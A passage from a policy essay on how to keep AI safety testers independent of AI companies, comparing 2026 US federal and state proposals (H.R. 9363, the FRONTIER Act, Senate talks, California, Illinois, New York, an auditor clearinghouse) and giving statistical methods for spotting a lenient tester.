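The institute has repeatedly made its tests harder. In 2012 it added a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier, a type of crash the government's ratings did not cover. Of the first 11 models tested, all midsize luxury cars, only three were rated good or acceptable. Carmakers then redesigned their vehicles. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one would have earned the top rating. Some manufacturers had mainly strengthened the side they expected the institute to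 hit, so it began to rate the passenger side too.

A tester paid by the carmakers would have had much less reason to look. The test results also seem to reflect how well cars protect people in real crashes. In 2011, the institute's own researchers found that, after adjusting for other differences, drivers of cars rated good for side crashes were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated poor.

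Insurers are not neutral. Wansley warns that they also lobby for rules that let them refuse claims or turn away risky customers, so he advises against just giving them more money. He would instead widen what they cover, for example by requiring people to buy insurance, so that insurers lose more when things go wrong. Insurers may resist this too. Car insurers fought compulsory insurance for decades because they didn't want to cover bad drivers.

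### What AI's insurers and customers have done

A few insurers have started to play this role for AI. In spring 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. It assesses each tool before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched that July, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Both companies lose money if they approve a bad product, but they also need customers, who can go to a less strict insurer.

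Larger insurers have been more interested in avoiding AI risk than in covering it. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Since January 2026 insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that excludes AI has no financial reason to care how strictly anyone tests AI.

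Car insurers also have advantages that AI insurers lack. They see huge numbers of similar accidents every year, so they can calculate what a better bumper is worth. AI insurers have few past losses to learn from, and one fault in a popular model could hit thousands of customers in the same week. No AI insurer could cover the losses from a very large catastrophe. Within a few years, AI insurers could become useful supporters of strict testing for ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a company's records. But they are unlikely to pay for tests of biological danger unless the law requires developers to insure against it.

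Banks and hospitals have strong reasons to want honest tests of the products they buy. In 2011 American bank supervisors told banks to check the models they buy as well as the ones they build. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance advising hospitals to monitor their AI tools and report safety problems confidentially. Other businesses hire testers such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, to evaluate AI systems. Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and don't check how often a model writes insecure software.

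All of this work protects the customer but does little to help the center. A bank that has paid for a private test may see less need for a public one, except when the test is one no bank could do by itself, such as testing a version of the model without safeguards. Banks and hospitals could tell Congress that they depend on the center for such tests, and legislators who distrust both AI companies and AI campaigners might listen.

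Security agencies and allied governments also have to deal with people who misuse AI models. But the agencies answer to the same president as the center, and allied governments have no vote on the center's budget.

### The September 2026 letter

Advocacy groups made the clearest attempt to balance the AI companies. Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate on 16 September 2026, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The signatories included AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, and consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, also signed. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was one of the individuals.

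They called for government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", and wrote that technology companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust. They wanted compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They also wanted Congress to set minimum rules and let states go further.

| Issue | The September coalition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
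|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word on safety | Government, through binding standards | The developer, after a compulsory evaluation | Government, at least for catastrophic risks |
| State laws | Keep them and allow stricter ones | Replace them where they cover the same risks | Keep them until a federal law is at least as strong |
| Money for the center | No request | More | Well-funded teams in NIST |

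The coalition's position on authority is closer to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's, although Anthropic would let Congress start with something lighter. The bottom row is more surprising, because the signatories didn't mention the center or ask for money for any public tester. Some of them have done so elsewhere, including in the 2024 letters they signed alongside the companies. But people who want strict rules won't necessarily defend the center's appropriation when it comes up for a vote.

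The coalition is politically broad, which is an advantage on Carpenter's account, but every signatory is a nonprofit, and no insurer, bank or hospital signed. The 20 signatures may also represent fewer than 20 independent sources of support, because AI safety groups often share donors. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded one signatory, the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The institute has been tough on AI companies, but critics could make the same complaint about it that they make about METR.

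Calls for safety standards can also come from within the industry. In November, Chamber of Progress, a coalition that technology companies help fund, asked the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026).

### When attention fades

By Olson's reasoning, groups like those in the September coalition should struggle to find active supporters. Moss and Carpenter describe case studies by the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, who found that consumers organise more often than this theory predicts. He thinks they have influence because politicians and the public see their demands as legitimate, whereas an industry has to explain why its demands would help anyone else.

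Widely spread interests do best after something has gone wrong. In 1980, after news reports about chemicals buried at Love Canal in New York, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's fierce objections. Mine safety officials also become more aggressive after a well-publicised disaster, according to research that Moss and Carpenter cite. The September letter fits this pattern. It came two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and its signatories pointed to a summer of AI incidents and to whistleblowers.

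Budget votes come every year, but public interest in an accident could fade between them. If it halved every four months, only an eighth would be left after a year. By then, the campaigners would probably have moved on, as in Bernstein's life cycle, with Common Cause turning to elections and Public Citizen to medicines or trade. Even in September, Curi found a general view that quick action from Washington was unlikely.

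Ayres and Braithwaite thought that tripartism could survive long periods of apathy, because it needs only a few people to read the reports and raise the alarm when something looks wrong. For the US center, those people would need published reports and a reason to keep reading them in quiet years. An insurer with claims to pay would have such a reason, and so would a salaried public advocate.

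## How well do the 2026 proposals protect independence?

Insurers and public advocates can read only published reports, and Congress and the states are still deciding what will be published. The table compares seven measures from 2026: two House bills, a set of Senate negotiations, new laws in California and Illinois, New York's state testing programme, and a plan from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. A dash marks a point that published descriptions leave open.

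| Measure | Who pays the tester | Who picks the tester | Legal right of access | Results published | Who can block a release | Effect on state laws | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Taxpayers | The law names the US center | No | If the director chooses | Nobody | None directly | Congress, through a yearly report |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Replaces those on audits, disclosure and incidents | Commerce Department and GAO |
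| Senate talks | Taxpayers | Commerce Secretary | Yes | – | Government, with a role for courts | Blocks those on certain risks | – |
| California | Client | Client, from a state registry | – | – | Nobody | Adds to them | State agency |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Adds to them | – |
| New York | State | State | No | – | Nobody | Adds to them | State government |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Clearinghouse | – | – | – | – | Clearinghouse, under government oversight |

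Of these seven proposals, only the Senate plan would both stop developers from choosing their tester and give the tester a legal right to examine their products, but it is also one of the furthest from becoming law.

### H.R. 9363 and the US center

Obernolte's bill to write the US center into law, H.R. 9363, would make the office harder to close but would do little to make its staff less dependent on the companies. Under the June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), developers would give access through voluntary agreements, and the center's director would have no regulatory or enforcement powers. The companies would keep most of their leverage through voluntary access, because a developer that disliked the center's last report on it could let its agreement lapse.

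No government could regulate an activity using information that a developer gave the center about it, so the staff also could not pass a company's records of a failing safeguard to a state regulator for enforcement.

The section creating the center would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The companies' lobbyists could offer or withhold their help with the renewal, much as drug makers can when the FDA's fees come up for renewal.

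The director would gain some protection from superiors by being able to bypass the Commerce Secretary and send assessments to the National Security Council, which advises the president. The secretary would also have to report to two congressional committees each year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. But the report would not have to list the models tested or the faults found, so the committees could not use it to judge whether the tests were strict.

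The bill had still not become law by December.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, relies mainly on private testers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties would grow with its size, measured over the previous three years:

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development costs would hire an outside auditor every year, to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework.
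- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such costs would also hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a government licence, to judge whether its safety measures were adequate.

The licensed assessors would have several useful protections. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to describe any important limits on their access in their reports. At least every six months, they would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to soften it before the government saw it.

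The companies would keep most of their leverage by choosing and paying the assessors. The bill bars a developer from making a yearly auditor's fee depend on the result, and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Those bans don't cover licensed assessors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write their conflict-of-interest rules. The bill sets no minimum term for an assessor, so unless the Under Secretary added one, a developer could replace a strict assessor when the contract ran out.

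An assessor that was lenient with a client would risk losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer never made.

This rule gives assessors a reason to report faults, but only if hidden faults are likely enough to be discovered. Suppose a client is worth $5 million to an assessor, and the licence is worth $40 million in future profits. If a hidden fault has a 10% chance of being discovered, keeping quiet costs the assessor $4 million on average, less than the client is worth. If the chance is 20%, the average cost rises to $8 million, and the assessor does better to report the fault.

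Lawsuits would add very little to that risk. A licensed assessor would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and the victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity is reasonable, since few firms would assess a frontier model if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill as a step towards a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". With so much immunity, the verifiers would mostly be accountable to the Under Secretary, who might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms had one.

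The bill's standard also gives assessors plenty of room to favour a developer. A developer's protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose everyone agrees that a model will bring $30 billion in benefits and that the worst accident would cost $1 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of that accident at 1% expects a loss of $10 billion and approves the protections, while one who puts it at 4% expects a loss of $40 billion and rejects them. With so few past accidents, it would be hard to prove either assessor wrong.

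Each developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of its regular assessment reports within 30 days of receiving them. The redactions could protect trade secrets, among other things. The federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general could object to a redaction, and the Under Secretary would decide. The duty to publish would not cover the supplemental reports in which an assessor withdraws an earlier clean finding. The public might therefore keep relying on a clean result for months after the government learned it was wrong.

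GAO would report every year on how many assessors there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the AI industry. Its reports could show that all the assessors depended on the same two clients, but they might miss an overly lenient assessment because GAO would not have to repeat any assessments. The Under Secretary could order a repeat at any time.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. This would protect developers from surprise orders like the one against Anthropic in June, at least where officials cited such a risk. But it would make one political appointee the only federal official who could act on an assessor's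 warning.

The bill defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If a developer built an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, the bill's duties would not apply to it unless Congress changed the law.

Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, but Lau and colleagues wrote that Trahan was still rewriting the bill at the start of December.

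### Government auditors in the Senate talks

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a more direct approach in September. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a model, and the company could challenge the decision there. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

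Government auditors would not lose a fee by failing a product. But if the final bill allowed but did not require the secretary to send auditors, companies could concentrate their lobbying on that decision. They could also argue over the meaning of "reasonable", which Reuters could not establish.

The talks had not produced a law by December. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, even with the new Democratic majorities.

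Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill, under which the government would have narrower power to block models than under some of the options in its June framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Outside evaluators would have to register with the department, and the bill would override some state laws on evaluation and incident reporting.

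### What the states have passed

States have moved faster than Congress. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws that California enacted in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone who isn't on it from selling or carrying out AI audits.

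In California, companies will probably have the most influence while the working groups write the standards, because developers know more than anyone else about how their models work. If the groups settled on a checklist that every large developer already met, a registered auditor could follow it honestly and find no problems. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature told a state commission to study licensing auditors and recommend a bill.

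Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. It also sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing the results. Developers keep the most leverage through their choice of auditor, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. The law was in place by December, but there were no audits yet to judge it by.

In November, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists, none of them picked by developers, will contribute, using computers from a $500 million public-private partnership. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. Companies therefore keep their leverage by controlling access. They can decline to show the scientists a version without safeguards, and the scientists are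 unlikely to find a fault before release.

State officials also face pressure from companies and from Washington. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier models cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Still, when several states have their own overseers, a company or president who wants to silence all of them has more people to persuade.

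### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the system closest to the one that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. The proposed federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers to support them, and assign auditors to developers.

The proposal is partly a response to recent Supreme Court decisions, including the June ruling that let the president dismiss agency leaders. If public testers will be more exposed to politics, private auditors under public supervision might keep some distance from both the White House and the companies. But the president could still dismiss the head of the clearinghouse, and a replacement could assign lenient auditors to favoured companies. Assigning auditors by a published lottery would make that harder.

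The fees are opt-in, so developers' greatest leverage would be their ability to stay out. Those that expected a bad audit would have the most reason not to join. Customers, insurers or government buyers could change that by insisting on an audit from the clearinghouse. The plan was published in September and remains a proposal.

### How preemption protects a soft tester

A tester who goes easy on a company is least likely to be caught when nobody else can examine the same model. Preemption therefore matters for independence as well as for how much regulation companies face.

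The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The ban would cover any state requirement to give an auditor access to a model or its test results. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the laws the ban targets.

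Illinois could then no longer require a developer to admit an auditor under state law. If a federally licensed assessor left a fault out of its report, the state would lose its best chance of finding it. In the earlier example, a hidden fault had a 10% chance of being discovered, and the assessor was better off keeping quiet. If state auditors would raise that chance to 20%, removing them would also weaken the federal licence rule. Outsiders would lose the chance to compare state and federal assessors, as economists did with bank examiners.

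The bill would leave the states with a smaller role. State attorneys general could receive the assessors' reports, dispute redactions and sue developers for breaking the federal law, but they would rely mostly on what the assessors chose to report. If the Justice Department sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. An administration that wanted to help a company might therefore try to block the state's case by bringing a weak case of its own and settling it.

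New York's testing programme would probably survive, since it places no duties on developers. But its scientists would lose the disclosures that state law requires and would have to rely on the federal ones.

The bill could also leave a gap in oversight. It sets no delayed start date for its ban on state laws, but gives developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. Licensed assessments would take longer to begin, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the largest developers would have a year after the first licence to hire an assessor. If the bill had become law in January 2027 and the first licence had been issued six months after the rules were ready, the assessments might not have begun until January 2029.

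Trahan's November revision would let more protective state laws stand. That would preserve much of the outside check, though companies could argue in court over which laws were more protective. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had raised a similar worry among state lawmakers. It included a temporary ban on some state AI laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains. In a letter that month, 203 state lawmakers warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

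### The case for one strong federal tester

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines. The country also has too few specialists for every state to have a good testing office. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer, whose bill would have the National Security Agency review models, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

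Suppose one strong federal office finds 80% of serious faults, while each of four weak state offices finds 20%. If the state offices' successes are independent of one another, together they find 59%. They probably find less, because weak offices are likely to use the same published tests and miss the same faults. The federal office is the better choice as long as its staff report more than 59% of all serious faults.

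But that condition is in doubt. A strong office whose managers withhold half of its findings reports only 40%, and its reputation for skill makes people less likely to question the result. Concentrating the experts in one place also gives companies and presidents a single director to pressure.

Congress could pay for a strong federal office and still leave room for a few small state ones. Adding one state office would raise the share of faults found from 80% to only 84%. But if federal managers hid five serious faults, a state office with a 20% chance of finding each one would have a 67% chance of exposing at least one. A weak second tester can therefore be a useful check on a strong one even if it finds few new faults.

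Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government do the testing at first, because there is no independent private market for it yet, and hand work to approved private assessors as one develops. The government would keep the authority to act if those assessors failed. Starting with government testing would concentrate scarce expertise, but outsiders would still need a way to tell whether the government's testers were strict.

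### How to tell that a tester is going soft

No single sign is conclusive, because each of them can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| A second tester finds faults that the first missed | The second had more time or better access | Results on the same model under equal conditions |
| Incidents follow a clean result | No tester finds everything | The incident and the dangers the staff tested for |
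| Reports stay unpublished | Security, or orders from above | The share published for each developer |
| Staff change a test at a developer's request | The test contained a mistake | The results before and after, and the reason given |
| Staff leave to work for developers | Specialists have few other employers | Earlier reports on the new employer and on its rivals |

Faults found by a second tester are the most informative, because the overlap between the two lists shows how much the first tester is missing. If the first tester finds 12 serious faults across a group of models and the second finds 10, 6 of which are also on the first list, then the first tester caught 60% of the faults the second one found. Its 12 faults are therefore probably about 60% of the total, which would be 20. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

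The next year, the first tester reports only four faults in a new group of models. The second tester again finds ten, only two of which are on the first list. The estimated total is still 20, so the first tester's shorter list doesn't show that the models have become safer. Its share of the estimated total has fallen from 60% to 20%, which means its staff have either lost skill or access, or become less strict.

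The method assumes that one tester's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice both testers will find the obvious faults, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. A sharp fall in one tester's share is therefore more informative than the exact total.

Incidents provide slower evidence, and one incident after a clean result proves little, since even a good tester will miss some serious faults. It is more worrying if the staff never tested for a well-known danger, or found the fault and called it minor. Outsiders might have trouble checking this under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would report serious incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, and the department's yearly report to Congress would combine them without naming the companies. Readers could not match an incident to an earlier clean result unless someone else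 made the incident public.

If the tester keeps a public list of every test it starts, outsiders can better judge why some reports go unpublished. Suppose it publishes nine out of ten reports on companies that never lobby for it, but only three out of ten on its main supporters. Secrecy rules that apply to everyone would not explain the difference. If it publishes almost nothing about any American company, as CAISI did after June, an order from its superiors is at least as likely an explanation as leniency towards its supporters.

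Whether staff repeated a test before changing its result is a better sign of their independence than how many changes helped the developer. Companies look hardest for mistakes that make them look bad, so most corrections will favour them even if the staff are honest. If staff usually repeat tests for small developers but take a powerful supporter's word, they are treating that supporter more gently.

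Testers leaving for AI companies is the weakest sign of capture, because in a small field both strict and lenient testers will end up at the same few companies. A pattern would be stronger evidence, such as the people who wrote the harshest reports repeatedly being moved to other work.

### Why a low failure rate proves nothing

The share of models a tester fails is not enough to judge how good the tester is. In this invented example, two testers fail the same share, although one is perfect and the other is nearly useless.

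| | Strict tester | Soft tester |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 40 | 40 |
| Models with a serious fault | 2 | 20 |
| Models failed | 2 | 2 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Faulty models passed | 0 | 18 |

A strict tester's failure rate can fall because developers who expect a thorough test will fix more faults before they submit a model. A rising rate doesn't prove strictness either, since the tester might be failing models over trivial faults and missing serious ones. Tests also don't always measure what testers think they measure, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that do so reliably are still notoriously hard to build.

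An outsider could tell these two testers apart by having someone else examine ten randomly chosen models from the 38 that each had passed. The strict tester passed no faulty models, so the second examiner would find none in that sample. Even an examiner who notices a serious fault only half the time would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one faulty model among the soft tester's ten.

The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could order repeat assessments of this kind, but the bill doesn't clearly require anyone to publish the results. Under H.R. 9363, a second examiner would need the developer's permission to test a model before its release.
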